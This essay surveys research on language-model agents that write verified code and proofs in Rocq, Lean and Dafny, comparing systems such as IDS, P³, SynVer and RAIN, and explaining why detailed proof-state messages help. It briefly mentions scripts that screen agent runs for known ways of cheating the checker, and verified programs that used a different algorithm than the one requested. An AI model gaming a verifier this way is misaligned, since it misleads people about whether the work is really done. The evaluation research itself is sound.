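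The other two assumptions favour interleaved checking. If three of the ten decisions can go wrong without any sign until the end, interleaved checking needs about 38 decisions instead of 14. Such hidden errors are realistic because Rocq accepts unfinished files even when their holes cannot be filled. Errors in real designs are also not independent. In a distributed store, almost every lemma depends on the data layout, so one bad layout makes many later steps fail together, however often the agent runs the checker.

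### Seven specifications for a replicated store

In the key-value stores of the IDS experiments, each machine with its copy of the data is called a replica. Clients use two operations: *put* writes a value under a key, and *get* reads it. Writes reach the replicas with varying delays and sometimes in a different order, so two replicas can give different answers at the same moment. A consistency specification determines which answers are acceptable. In plain words, Agarwal and colleagues used these seven:

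- *Read-your-writes*: a client's read reflects that client's own most recent write. Someone who changes their address and reloads the page doesn't see the old one.
- *Monotonic reads*: a client's reads never go back in time. Once a client has seen a value, later reads don't return an older one.
- *Monotonic writes*: every replica applies the writes of any one client in the order in which the client made them.
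- *Read-your-writes with monotonic writes*: the same implementation has to satisfy both.
- *Causal consistency*: a replica returns a value only if it also has everything that led up to that value. One operation leads to another if the same client did it earlier, or if the later operation read what the earlier one wrote.
- *Labelled causal consistency*: each write carries a topic label, and each client subscribes to some of the labels. The store enforces causal order for a client only on those.
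- *Chapar's causal consistency*: the version that came with the published Chapar store, which defines the property over the history of an execution instead of over recorded sets of dependencies.

The causal specifications are the difficult ones because they relate the actions of different clients. Suppose Ann stores a photo, Bob reads it and stores a comment, and Carol reads the comment from a replica that has not yet received the photo. Causal consistency forbids this, but the first three guarantees do not, because Carol has written nothing, has not seen the photo before, and is reading writes by two different people.

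Each specification is a store written as seven functions. A client sends a record of its session with each read request, and a function called a guard decides whether the replica may answer yet. Another guard does the same for writes. This abstract store can be inefficient because nobody has to run it. In the read-your-writes specification, for example, a client keeps a set of all its past writes, whereas an efficient implementation might keep only the number of the latest write to each key. The system has to produce such an implementation and a *refinement proof*, which shows that any observable behavior of the implementation is also possible in the abstract store.

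Agarwal and colleagues wrote six of the seven specifications with a verification expert. The five with their own files are each between 158 and 268 lines of Rocq. The finished work IDS produced is much longer, with 622 lines and 25 lemmas for read-your-writes, and 3,924 lines and 128 lemmas for labelled causal consistency.

### IDS against two coding agents

The comparison was with two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.6. Each system had three runs per specification, with the same prompt and limits on time and money. A run succeeded if Rocq accepted the complete proof, a script checking for several known ways of cheating found none, and the extracted program ran on a cluster of machines. The table gives the number of successful runs and the median hours and dollars. Where no run succeeded, the hours and dollars must be what the agent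 had used when it stopped.

| Specification | Codex | Claude Code | IDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-your-writes | 3 of 3, 4 h, $60 | 3 of 3, 3 h, $70 | 3 of 3, 2 h, $52 |
| Monotonic writes | 2 of 3, 5 h, $65 | 3 of 3, 4 h, $70 | 3 of 3, 3 h, $58 |
| Both of these | 0 of 3, 9 h, $125 | 1 of 3, 6 h, $110 | 3 of 3, 5 h, $93 |
| Monotonic reads | 0 of 3, 12 h, $130 | 0 of 3, 10 h, $140 | 3 of 3, 7 h, $102 |
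| Causal consistency | 0 of 3, 12 h, $160 | 0 of 3, 11 h, $170 | 2 of 3, 11 h, $155 |
| Labelled causal consistency | 0 of 3, 13 h, $180 | 0 of 3, 11 h, $160 | 3 of 3, 10 h, $136 |
| Chapar's causal consistency | 0 of 3, 12 h, $160 | 0 of 3, 11 h, $165 | 3 of 3, 10 h, $148 |
| Total | 5 of 21, 67 h, $880 | 7 of 21, 56 h, $885 | 20 of 21, 48 h, $744 |

Agarwal and colleagues count a specification as solved if at least two of the three runs succeed. By that measure, IDS solved all seven specifications, and each of the other agents solved two. IDS mostly ran on Codex, so a stronger model doesn't explain its lead over Codex.

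IDS's headline lead over Codex and Claude Code comes mostly from how it controls the search. Earlier checking explains at most a small part of it. Codex and Claude Code could run Rocq at any time, and they worked from the same prompt as the IDS agent that writes code and proof. That prompt asks for a file that type-checks after every move, so if they followed it, they too were checking throughout. They lacked IDS's second agent, which studies failures, and the software that decides when to call it. Agarwal and colleagues report that Codex and Claude Code kept the data layout suggested by the specification, never backtracked, and got stuck on the same hard cases.

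The budget also matters. On Chapar's specification, Agarwal and colleagues say that the other agents failed within 1.2 times the time and cost that IDS needed. On the other two causal specifications, Claude Code stopped after 11 hours, while IDS had needed 11 and 10 hours. These failures show that the agents were slower than IDS, but not what either would have done with three days. On the two specifications that every system solved, IDS was moderately faster and cheaper, taking 5 hours and $110 for the pair, compared with 7 hours and $140 for Claude Code and 9 hours and $125 for Codex.

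### Fixing the implementation before the proof

An ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes, tests the effect of timing more directly. IDS had to settle on an implementation before trying to prove it, and could not then change the code. It succeeded in 4 of 21 runs, compared with 20 without this restriction. Two of the successes were for read-your-writes, one was for monotonic writes and one was for monotonic reads, with none for the causal specifications.

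Three runs per specification is a small number, but the result points the same way on all seven. If fixing the implementation made no difference, the full system would come out ahead every time less than once in a hundred such experiments. (That treats the seven as separate tests, which is generous, since three of them are versions of causal consistency and one combines two others.)

Settling the code before attempting the proof does harm because the structure of a program largely determines the structure of its proof. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a function that returns the largest element of a non-empty list. The specification says that the result is in the list and that no element exceeds it. One implementation is recursive. If the list has one element, it returns that element, and otherwise it returns the larger of the first element and the maximum of the rest.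 The proof by induction has the same structure. The induction hypothesis is that the function is correct for the rest of the list, and comparing that result with the first element gives the correct result for the whole list.

The other implementation walks along the list with a running maximum, starting from the first element. It is shorter, and many programmers would prefer it, but the same induction fails. After one step, the running maximum may no longer be the first element of the remaining list, so the induction hypothesis, which covers only walks that start from the first element, does not apply. The proof needs a more general lemma: for *every* starting value and every list, the result is either the starting value or an element of the list, and is at least as large as the starting value and every element. Nothing in the specification suggests this lemma, so the agent has to discover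 it unless it can still change the code and switch to the first program.

For a function this small, a good model will find the lemma. But in a replicated store, the wrong layout can mean the agent has to prove a statement about every replica and every message in transit at once. IDS completed the Chapar proof only after abandoning such a layout, which a system with a fixed implementation can't do.

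This also means that the ablation measures more than timing. An engineer who checks a program only at the end can usually rewrite it if the proof fails. The ablated system could not, so its 4 of 21 is the result of both checking late and never revising. A fairer version of end-only checking would let the agent rewrite the whole implementation after a failed proof, as in the invented calculation, but Agarwal and colleagues did not test that.

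IDS succeeded in 8 of 21 runs when it lacked the agent that redesigns after a failure but kept interleaved checking and the freedom to edit the code. The difference between 8 and 4 is a rough estimate of what interleaving adds without that agent, and it is a difference of only four runs. IDS succeeded in 5 runs without the agent that suggests help for a stuck proof, and in 1 when it received bare verdicts instead of Rocq's error messages. Several parts of the system are therefore necessary for the hard specifications, and their contributions can't be added up.

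The timing of checks matters less for small functions. VERINA is a set of 189 Lean tasks, mostly textbook algorithms, and each requires a program and a proof. The full IDS system solved 176 tasks, and the version with its implementation held fixed solved 160. Plain Claude Code solved 149 and plain Codex 136. Since IDS beat both even with its implementation fixed, its advantage on these tasks has more to do with how it helps the prover than with when it checks the code.

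VERINA may also be too easy to show whether the timing of checks matters. Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) point out in *WybeCoder* that many of VERINA's specifications already contain a function that computes the answer. In one task, the program must count the list elements below a threshold, and the specification includes a formula that counts them. An agent can copy the formula into the program, and the proof is then immediate whether the agent checks it during construction or at the end.

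### Does the proof push the code towards slow programs?

An agent that chooses code partly to make the proof easier may choose code that is worse in other respects. Li and colleagues give the example of searching a sorted array. Checking every element in turn is much easier to prove correct than binary search, which repeatedly halves the range, but it doesn't take advantage of the sorted order. They therefore added an instruction about the required algorithm or running time to every task in their tests.

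In the IDS experiments, the data layouts that suited the proof also made the stores fast. On Chapar's specification, the IDS store handled three times as many operations per second as one of the two published implementations. On causal consistency and monotonic reads, the IDS stores were up to 1.4 times as fast as the experts' reference versions, and on read-your-writes their speed was within about 20 per cent of the reference. The reference versions store their data as a function from keys to values. Every write wraps the old function in a new one, and a read has to unwrap the layers, so the store slows down as writes accumulate. IDS instead used lists and trees whose size depends on the number of keys.

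Agarwal and colleagues attribute these layouts to the requirements of the proof. That is probably part of the reason, but the agent also has instructions to prefer concrete records and lists to functions that grow with each update. IDS also benchmarks the candidates it has verified and steers towards the fastest. Without that feedback, its stores were on average about 30 per cent slower.

### A hundred implementations and no proof

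An alternative to interleaving is to generate many finished programs in the hope that one is right. Agarwal and colleagues tried this with Codex on four of the properties: read-your-writes, monotonic writes, monotonic reads and causal consistency. For each property, Codex wrote 100 implementations in separate sessions, in which it could compile, test and edit the code but did not write a proof. Another Codex session, which could also run tests, then picked the best one. Codex had the formal specification in one version of the experiment and only a paragraph of prose in the other.

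The chosen program then had to pass two stages. The first was a fixed scenario with several clients, designed to provoke violations. If the program passed, IDS tried to prove that it refined the specification.

| Property | Given the formal specification | Given a paragraph of prose |
|---|---|---|
| Read-your-writes | passed the scenario, proved | passed the scenario, not proved |
| Monotonic writes | passed the scenario, not proved | passed the scenario, not proved |
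| Monotonic reads | failed the scenario | failed the scenario |
| Causal consistency | failed the scenario | failed the scenario |

One of four programs was proved correct with the formal specification, and none with prose. The four failures in the scenario are conclusive, because a single forbidden answer proves a program wrong. They also show that Codex's own tests were a weak check on the harder properties, since it chose from 100 programs and still picked one that failed in a prepared scenario.

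The three programs that passed the scenario without a proof are less informative. IDS ran out of budget without proving them correct on every reachable state, which doesn't show that a proof is impossible, although Agarwal and colleagues describe it that way. In the prose version, Codex never saw the formal specification against which IDS judged its program, so some failures may reflect a different reading of the paragraph.

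Only the chosen program went through the two stages, so nobody knows how many of the other 99 were correct. In the calculation with ten decisions, a batch of 100 complete builds would contain at least one correct build 94 per cent of the time, but identifying it would require a proof in the case of a distributed store. Generating the candidates and choosing one cost between $26 and $48 per property, less than the $52 to $155 that IDS spent on these four properties. One could therefore afford several attempts at a proof if there were a good way to decide which candidates to try to prove correct.

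### Proving afterwards by design

SynVer, described in *LLM-Assisted Synthesis of High-Assurance C Programs* (Mukherjee, Lu and Delaware, 2024), deliberately separates writing a program from proving it correct. One language model writes a C function from a formal specification, an English description and a few examples. A second model then helps to prove the function correct in Rocq, using an existing library for reasoning about C. In the tests from the paper's 2025 revision, both models were GPT-5 mini.

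The system fully verified 34 of 48 programs. It produced only partial proofs for the other 14, but Mukherjee and colleagues examined those programs by hand and judged them correct. The programs average ten lines, and the longest has 31. A typical one adds an element to a linked list or looks up a key in a search tree.

SynVer takes the proof into account in the first phase through fixed rules instead of feedback. The generated code may not contain loops or call helper functions that have no specification. As with the largest-element example, a loop would need a separate invariant, whereas a recursive function can use its own specification as the induction hypothesis. Without explicit instructions to follow these rules, only 18 of 43 programs complied, and most of the failures were due to loops. With the instructions, every program complied on the first attempt.

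Such rules work when a system's designers know beforehand what makes a proof hard, as they largely do for short C functions. For a replicated store, the useful rule would be something like "keep one entry per key and client", but Agarwal and colleagues' system arrived at this layout only after another had failed.

SynVer does not revise the program once the second phase begins. If the second model declares a goal unsolvable, the system returns to the previous goal in the proof and tries other tactics there. If the 14 programs really are correct, interleaving would not have prevented any bugs in them, and could have helped only by producing a different program with an easier proof.

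Some of the failures show the limits of immediate checking within a proof. In three cases, the proof had to show that a suitable value exists, and the model supplied a wrong one. Rocq accepted the step because it accepts any step whose new goals would be sufficient to prove the current one. The system never detected the mistake in one case. In the other two, it detected the mistake much later and could not get back quickly because it retreats one goal at a time. The calculation with ten decisions favours interleaving much less when mistakes are detected this late.

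### Evidence from later models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the seven store specifications with newer models by early December 2026. Li and colleagues published the closest independent comparison in August 2026. They tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 on VERINA, on AlgoVeri (a set of 77 classical algorithms), and on 108 tasks they built from open-source libraries. The library tasks often require several functions to work together. In a model of a configuration tool, for example, one function must retrieve the same value that another stored earlier.

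Each model ran as three different agents. The plain agent had Lean but no advice about strategy. The sequential agent was told to write the program first and prove it afterwards. The third agent, P³, first wrote a plan covering both the program and its proof, including the lemmas the proof would probably need.

The sequential agent did better than the plain one in six of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark and worse in the other six, and the gap was never more than 4.3 percentage points. Telling an agent to leave the proof until later therefore made little difference, perhaps because plain agents tend to work that way already. P³ beat both agents in all twelve combinations, leading the better of the two by 4.6 to 11.2 points. With Opus 4.7, P³ solved 74.6 per cent of VERINA, the plain agent 68.8 and the sequential agent 68.3. On the library tasks, P³ solved 22.2 per cent, the plain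 agent 13.9 and the sequential agent 17.6.

To test whether planning of any kind would have produced the gain, Li and colleagues added an agent that planned the implementation but was not allowed to think about invariants, lemmas or the structure of the proof. It scored 3.3 to 8.3 points below P³. It solved 13.9 per cent of the library tasks, fewer than the sequential agent, which had no plan. Li and colleagues suggest that functions that are reasonable individually can be hard to connect in a theorem about all of them.

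The gains came from thinking about the proof before choosing the code, not from more frequent checking. P³ writes its plan before Lean has checked anything, then writes the code in full, and only then fills in the proof. Interleaved checking forces the agent to think about the proof early, because it has to start proving while the code can still change. A model that plans well may get much of the benefit with fewer checks. P³ kept its first plan in 131 of the 141 VERINA tasks it solved with Opus 4.7.

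Planning also reduced wasted work. On VERINA and AlgoVeri, the sequential agents abandoned both code and proof and started again in 18 to 35 per cent of runs, depending on the model. P³ started again in 5 to 12 per cent. Li and colleagues ran each combination only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. A difference of 3.3 points on AlgoVeri is only two or three tasks.

How the work is organised around the checker can matter as much as the plan. Gloeckle and colleagues built a system that divides the unproved goals among many agents and changes the code only when one of them judges its goal unprovable. They compared it with a single agent that keeps revising its file in response to Lean's errors. The single agent did better on VERINA with three of the four models they tried in both arrangements. With Claude Opus 4.5, it solved 74.1 per cent, while the multi-agent system solved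 66.7 per cent.

Newer models have also weakened the case against proving afterwards, at least for code already known to be provable. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, gave agents 100 theorems from existing Lean projects with the proofs removed. Plain Claude Code with Opus 5 proved 99 or 100 of them, depending on the effort setting, and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol proved 93 or 97. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, report a similar change on a benchmark of Rust programs. The best model in the benchmark's original test proved 13.95 per cent of the programs at the first attempt, and agents using GPT-6 Luna and Opus 5.5 have now proved all of them.

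Both benchmarks start from code that is known to have a proof. A model that can prove almost any true statement about a short program loses little by settling the code before starting the proof. But an agent's own first design for a replicated store may not be provable, and the IDS agent's first designs were the ones that failed.

In larger projects, interleaving code and proof can break finished proofs, a problem that small tasks don't reveal. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 multi-module Lean projects, both with the code supplied and with the code left for them to write. The best agent completed 27 of the 43 when it had to write code and proof together. Choosing the code helped when the agent could replace a difficult algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specification. On the harder projects it often hurt, because the agents rewrote functions that finished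 proofs elsewhere depended on, and those proofs stopped working. The calculation with ten decisions doesn't account for this, since it assumes that a correct decision stays correct.

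## What the proof assistant's messages tell the model

Frequent checking helps only if the agent can tell from a failure what to change. When a step fails, Rocq can report where it failed, what was left to prove at that point and which facts were available. An agent with this information can work out what to change much more easily than one that learns only that the file is wrong.

### The parts of a failure message

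*Adaptive Proof Refinement with LLM-Guided Strategy Selection* (2025) explains proof failures with a textbook theorem about `leb`, a function that compares two natural numbers and returns true or false. The theorem is that if `leb n m` returns true, then n ≤ m. The proof goes by induction on `n`, and the failure occurs in the case where both numbers are at least 1, so that they have the form `n + 1` and `m + 1`. A full report of this failure would contain:

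- *Location*: the line of the file at which the proof broke off.
- *Failing tactic*: `apply n_le_m_sn_le_sm in H`, which tries to use a lemma on the hypothesis `H`.
- *Reason*: the lemma has the form `n ≤ m → n + 1 ≤ m + 1`, and Rocq cannot apply it to a hypothesis of the form `leb (n + 1) (m + 1) = true`.
- *Remaining goal*: `n + 1 ≤ m + 1`.
- *Hypotheses*: `H` itself, and the induction hypothesis, which gives `n ≤ m` whenever `leb n m = true`.

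From the reason alone, an agent can see that the lemma needs an inequality and that `H` is an equation about `leb`. Turning `H` directly into an inequality would mean proving `n + 1 ≤ m + 1`, which is the goal itself. The agent can instead simplify `H` to `leb n m = true`, because `leb` compares two positive numbers by subtracting one from each. The induction hypothesis then gives `n ≤ m`, and applying the lemma to that proves the goal. The agent had picked the right lemma but applied it to the wrong fact, and it could hardly have discovered this mistake without seeing the last two items on the list.

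Rocq normally leaves out those two items when a coding agent runs it from the command line. *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the tactic `rewrite H1`, which uses an equation to replace one expression in the goal with another. The tactic fails with the message "Found no subterm matching", followed by the expression that Rocq looked for. The agent may have used the equation in the wrong direction, chosen the wrong equation, or made a mistake several steps earlier and arrived at a goal it did not expect. The message is consistent with all three explanations, but seeing the goal would usually show which is right.

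Zhou and colleagues' agent, RAIN, uses software to recover the missing information. The software splits the file into individual commands, finds the one that failed, and inserts a temporary query just before it. It then runs Rocq again and adds the goals and hypotheses to the original error. It does the same wherever the model has left a proof unfinished with `Admitted`, so the next attempt starts from the open goal.

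Rocq also stops at the first error. If a proof has four branches and three are faulty, an agent has to repair the first before it learns about the second. RAIN temporarily admits the failing branch so that errors in later branches appear in the same report. Three similar errors may come from a mistake in the step that created the branches, and repairing them one at a time would then waste effort.

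Lean prints the proof state with many of its errors. *OProver* (2026), which describes a Lean prover, gives a sample message from `linarith`, a tactic that looks for contradictions among linear inequalities. The message reports that `linarith` found no contradiction, and lists the hypotheses x ≤ y and y ≤ 0 above the goal `False`. The hypotheses and goal are enough to work out what went wrong, though the message doesn't explain it. Both hypotheses hold when x and y are 0, so they don't contradict each other and no other tactic will succeed either. The proof needs a further fact, such as 0 < x, or it should never have reached this goal.

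### A goal that reveals a missing case

*ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer repair, on a proof obligation that a verification tool generated from a C program. The program works through an array. Its loop invariant is that every element before position `i` fits in a signed 32-bit integer (between −2,147,483,648 and 2,147,483,647). A separate hypothesis is that the element at position `i` fits as well. The task is to prove that the element at some position `i1`, where i1 ≤ i, also fits.

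ProofCoder, their Rocq agent, first applied the invariant directly to `i1`. The invariant holds only for positions greater than 0 and strictly smaller than `i`, so Rocq replaced the goal with these two conditions. The first, 0 < i1, was among the hypotheses. For the second, the agent tried `lia`, a tactic for integer arithmetic, and it failed. The software returned the number of the failing line and the proof state at that point:

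- the open goal was `i1 < i`
- the hypotheses contained `i1 ≤ i`

The two statements differ only when i1 = i. The goal is false in that case, so no tactic can prove it, and comparing the statements shows that this case is missing from the proof. The agent split the proof into two cases with the statement "i1 < i or i1 = i", which `lia` proves from i1 ≤ i. The invariant then applied in the first case.

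In the second half, Rocq replaced `i1` with `i`, which left the agent to prove that the element at position `i` lies between the two limits. The hypothesis about this element should have closed the goal, but the tactic `assumption`, which looks for a hypothesis identical to the goal, failed. The hypothesis used a defined name, `is_sint32`, where the goal had the limits written out. The agent asked Rocq for the definition and found that it gave the upper limit as "less than 2,147,483,648" instead of "at most 2,147,483,647". These are equivalent for integers, so the agent, again changing only the failing lines, expanded the definition and used `lia` to finish the proof.

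An earlier Rocq agent, AutoRocq, failed on the same theorem even though it found the right case split. In the second half it also printed the definition of `is_sint32`, but it never expanded the name in the hypothesis. Instead, it kept trying to rewrite the expression for the element's address in memory until its token budget ran out. The list of hypotheses contained the fact it needed the whole time, but a model still has to recognise which part of a proof state matters for a repair.

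### Proof states and plausible criticism

An agent could also look for errors by asking a language model to criticise the proof. Suppose a model wrote this about the first attempt above: "The invariant covers the elements up to `i`, and `i1` is at most `i`, so the invariant applies." This sounds competent, but it is wrong when `i1 = i`. A second model might still accept it, since nothing in the exchange requires checking that case. Rocq calculates the open goal by substituting `i1` into the conditions of the invariant and removing whatever the tactics have proved, so `i1 < i` is left over regardless of what a model writes about the proof.

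Checks by a language model do let errors through. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, translated thousands of program specifications between languages and had a language model compare each translation with its original. They later inspected a random sample of the tasks that models had solved, and judged that about 15 per cent were poorly translated.

A language model can, however, check things that a verifier cannot. Bubble sort and merge sort both satisfy the sorting specification, so a verifier accepts either, even if the task asked for merge sort. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a model judge whether each verified program uses the algorithm the task named. A model's criticism can also be useful when it starts from a real proof state. ProofCoder's model writes a short diagnosis before each action, and without the diagnosis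 the agent proved fewer theorems at a higher cost.

### IDS without the messages

IDS passes on Rocq's messages without summarising or rewording them. After a failed check, its software finds each line that contains `Error:` and copies it into the agent's next prompt, with the two lines before it and the four lines after it. It adds the goal, the hypotheses and any backtrace, which shows the chain of tactics that led to the failure. *OProver* describes the same policy for Lean, on the grounds that sorting errors into fixed categories would lose the names, types and goals that a repair often depends on.

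Agarwal and colleagues tested how much the detail in the proof assistant's messages matters by reducing them to "accepted" or "rejected". Successful runs on the seven store specifications fell from 20 out of 21 to 1. The one success was on read-your-writes, one of the two easiest specifications. On VERINA, the set of small Lean tasks, the number solved fell from 176 out of 189 to 110.

The proof assistant still checked every step in this experiment and accepted and rejected the same files as before, so the drop measures the value of the messages' content separately from that of checking. It was the largest drop of any ablation on both sets of tasks. On VERINA, plain Codex with Lean's messages solved more tasks than IDS without them.

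The length of the proofs helps to explain the result. Each of the four simpler store specifications led to a proof with 80 to 100 case splits on whether two keys or two clients are equal. If one case fails, a bare rejection doesn't show which one or why. An agent that changes one thing at a time can roughly locate the fault, but it still doesn't have the goal that it needed to prove there.

The ablation removed the location, the reason, the goal and the hypotheses together, so it can't show which of them the agent needs most. It also compares full messages with a condition that rarely occurs in practice, since even Rocq's plain command-line errors contain a location and a reason. Zhou and colleagues made a more realistic comparison on a sample of theorems from existing Rocq projects. RAIN, with its recovered goals and hypotheses, proved about as many theorems as general coding agents that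 used the ordinary Rocq command. It cost 48.8 per cent less than Claude Code running the model DeepSeek-v4-flash, and 17.3 per cent less than Codex running GPT-5.4. RAIN also has its own tools for finding lemmas, which probably account for part of the saving.

*ShannonProver* (2026), which describes a system for proofs about cryptography, more cleanly isolates the effect of how the proof state is displayed. One version of its agent saw the checker's plain output after each tactic, either the new goal or an error message, while the other saw a processed version of the proof state. Both made errors at about the same rate, but the errors led to far less extra work for the second agent. This fits the i1 example, in which ProofCoder's first attempt was an ordinary mistake and the proof state made it easy to correct. It also suggests that a strong agent with plain error messages will often finish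 the proof eventually, since it can insert commands that print the goals. The agents that saw only "accepted" or "rejected" mostly did not finish within their budgets.

### One interpreter in Rocq and in Dafny

If the content of messages matters this much, the choice of verification tool may matter too, because solver-backed verifiers report failures differently from proof assistants. The most direct comparison is *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (Fang and Xiong, May 2026). Fang and Xiong had an agent build an interpreter for the 47 instructions in the basic 32-bit set of RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions that a processor executes.

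The agent put everything that can be written as a mathematical function into a verified core, and left input and output to a thin layer of ordinary C++. For each instruction, it wrote a function from one machine state to the next. It then used the instruction manual to formulate properties the function should have, and wrote proofs of them. One instruction, JALR, jumps to an address calculated from a register and saves the address of the following instruction so that the program can return. The agent had to prove that the saved address is the current one plus 4, that the jump goes to the address the manual specifies, that the last bit of the new address is 0, and that memory and all other registers stay unchanged.

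Fang and Xiong ran the task once with Rocq and once with Dafny, using Claude Opus 4.7 and a 30-minute limit per run. When Rocq rejected a proof, the agent received the error, the proof state and the relevant source code. The Rocq run finished in time and produced 1,859 lines, made up of 821 lines of functions, 116 of type definitions, and 922 of properties and proofs. Extraction turned the core into 2,848 lines of C++. The complete interpreter passed 265 tests written by a language model and did not crash or hang on any of 98.2 million automatically varied inputs.

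The Dafny run produced 2,070 lines but did not complete the verification. Fang and Xiong inspected it and found that the solver kept timing out without giving any useful information about why. After each timeout, the agent tried a different formulation, until the half hour was over. A failed Rocq tactic, by contrast, left the agent a specific goal to work on.

This explanation is plausible and agrees with the IDS ablation, but it rests on one task, one time limit and one run per tool. With one run each, the difference could be luck. Waiting for the solver also used up the allotted time, so a three-hour limit might have produced a different result. And because the agent formulated its own properties, the two runs may not have been trying to prove the same things. Fang and Xiong do not claim that one tool is better in all settings, but they conclude that explicit proofs make Rocq better suited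 to language-model agents than solver-based verification. Supporting that conclusion would require varying the messages while keeping the tool the same, for example by giving the Dafny agent better diagnostics.

When Dafny's solver stops without proving a statement before the time limit, Dafny can name the postcondition or invariant that it failed to establish and the line concerned. Its messages are poor when the solver times out, and timeouts become common as programs grow.

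### Success rates in Dafny, Verus and Lean

On benchmarks of small programs, by contrast, models long did better with the solver-backed tools. The solver finds most of the proof, so the model has fewer steps to get wrong. Bursuc and colleagues gave nine models more than 2,000 specifications in each of three languages and asked for code and proof together. The models had five attempts at most of the tasks and saw the error messages after each failure. Zhao and colleagues' AlgoVeri is smaller, but each of its algorithms has the same specification in all three languages. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

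| Test | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, solved by at least one of nine models | 82 | 44 | 27 |
| Bursuc and colleagues, best single model in each language | 68 | 31 | 18 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Gemini-3 Flash | 40 | 25 | 8 |
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.3 Codex | 43 | 12 | 12 |

The headline figures of 82, 44 and 27 per cent combine the successes of all nine models, so no single model reached them. The task sets also differ. Many tasks are translations of one another, but a translation can make a specification easier or harder. Dafny still came first on all eight of the benchmark's task collections. The order of Verus and Lean is less clear, because Lean was ahead on two collections and within a percentage point of Verus on two more.

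Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Lean did badly partly because models had learned it mainly from pure mathematics, and partly because they received the proof state only five times per task, whereas a person writing Lean sees it all the time. A tool that reports goals in detail has little advantage if the agent receives those reports so rarely.

Dafny remained well ahead of Verus and Lean after Zhao and colleagues removed the differences between task sets. A drawback of this alignment is that a specification that works in all three languages may be unnatural in Lean. They also examined Gemini-3 Flash's errors. In Dafny, the model corrected its syntax and type errors within a few rounds and then worked on the logic. In Verus, it kept making syntax errors because it had to follow both Rust's rules and the verifier's. In Lean, many failures came from using lemmas that did not exist, and many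 others from failing to apply real ones correctly.

The experiment also shows that Dafny's messages can be very useful, though how useful depends a good deal on the model. Gemini-3 Flash's success rate in Dafny nearly tripled over 15 rounds of repair. GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker model, stopped improving after about three rounds, and for the same total number of attempts it did no better by repairing than by starting afresh each time. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it used the messages as extra context for another guess.

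Later results have overtaken most of these scores. In September 2025, the nine models in Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark together solved 25 per cent of its 189 Lean tasks from VERINA. In the IDS experiments of May 2026, even plain Codex solved 72 per cent. The later agents had stronger models and could run Lean many times instead of five. On Zhao and colleagues' Dafny tasks, IDS solved 65 of 77 and Claude Code solved 56. Gemini-3 Flash had solved 31 a few months earlier, or 43 counting verified programs that used the wrong algorithm.

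For short programs whose code is already given, the choice of tool now makes little difference to whether a strong model succeeds. When Serbanuta and colleagues had Opus 5.5 prove a whole Rust benchmark in Lean, the median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. They also gave it the original Verus versions of the 50 problems with the longest proofs, and it failed on only one. Of the Lean proofs, 71 per cent passed the first official check, but the agents could run Lean on scratch copies as often as they liked beforehand.

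The low Lean scores of 2025 reflected the models and how they were run, so they are a poor reason to avoid proof assistants today. Dafny's lead is also a weaker argument for solvers than it was. The question raised by the RISC-V study remains: what can an agent do when a large program exceeds the solver's time limit?

### Finding out why a solver failed

Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, have made the most progress on this problem of anyone discussed here. They used Claude Code with Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, under human supervision, to verify 37 algorithms in Dafny, mostly on graphs. The proofs total more than 74,000 lines. One covers the Hopcroft–Tarjan test for whether a network stays connected after any two points are removed, and they know of no earlier machine-checked proof of this algorithm.

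In their experience, the cause of a failure in Dafny is rarely clear. The statement may be false, an invariant may be too weak, a necessary fact may be missing, or the solver may have all the facts it needs but fail to find a proof because there are too many others. Each of these problems needs a different fix, but a timeout looks the same in every case.

The workflow uses measurements to distinguish them. Dafny's solver counts its work in resource units, and the team's tools report how many units each statement uses. The solver normally handles many statements together, but the agent can also have Dafny check each one in a separate query. If a statement passes alone but fails in the group, it is true and the solver is overloaded. One routine, which searches a graph for groups of points that are all connected to each other, needed 113.2 million units when the solver handled its statements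 together and 5.2 million when it handled them separately. Separate queries don't always help, since they can repeat work that a combined check would do only once. In another case, the solver ran out of memory until the agent hid some of the facts from it.

The most striking case is the Lengauer–Tarjan algorithm, which finds the points in a program that every route to a given point must pass through. One version of its main routine still had 36 timeouts and used about 2.1 billion units. The agent then hid the definitions of all the larger conditions from the solver and proved each fact the routine needs in a separate small lemma, with only the relevant definitions visible. The timeouts disappeared and usage fell to 144 million units. Hiding only some of the definitions had not been enough. The mathematics was already in place before this change, but the agent needed to know where the solver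 was using the most resources.

Measurement of this kind cannot make a false statement provable, so the team tests candidate invariants by running a Python version of the algorithm on random inputs. It looks for invariants that are false in some reachable state and for invariants that hold in every run but are too weak to prove the inductive step. The agent runs these tests again on any failure that remains after it has tried every technique for reducing the solver's load. It did this for seven failures, and all seven statements were false.

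Several of the proofs had stalled for weeks, and work on them resumed once the agent had these diagnostic tools. The project wasn't a controlled experiment, and the two models and the human advice may explain some of the progress. Still, the project largely answers Fang and Xiong's objection to solvers. Fang and Xiong's Dafny agent got stuck because a timeout contains so little information. Wesselink and colleagues obtained the missing information with about 25 techniques and a good deal of custom software, whereas Rocq and Lean routinely provide a readable goal.

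### When an accurate message misleads

A proof assistant's message can be correct and still mislead an agent. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) gives a small example. If a Rocq script uses the hypothesis m = n to prove the goal n = m, Rocq reports that it is unable to unify the two. They express the same fact, and one extra tactic that swaps the sides of an equation would fix the proof. The message describes a problem in the script but doesn't show whether the reasoning behind it is sound, so an agent might abandon a good argument, or fix the equation and continue with a bad one. The paper's system checks the reasoning separately. A second model turns the main inferences of a written argument into logical implications, so that a failed check points to a particular step.

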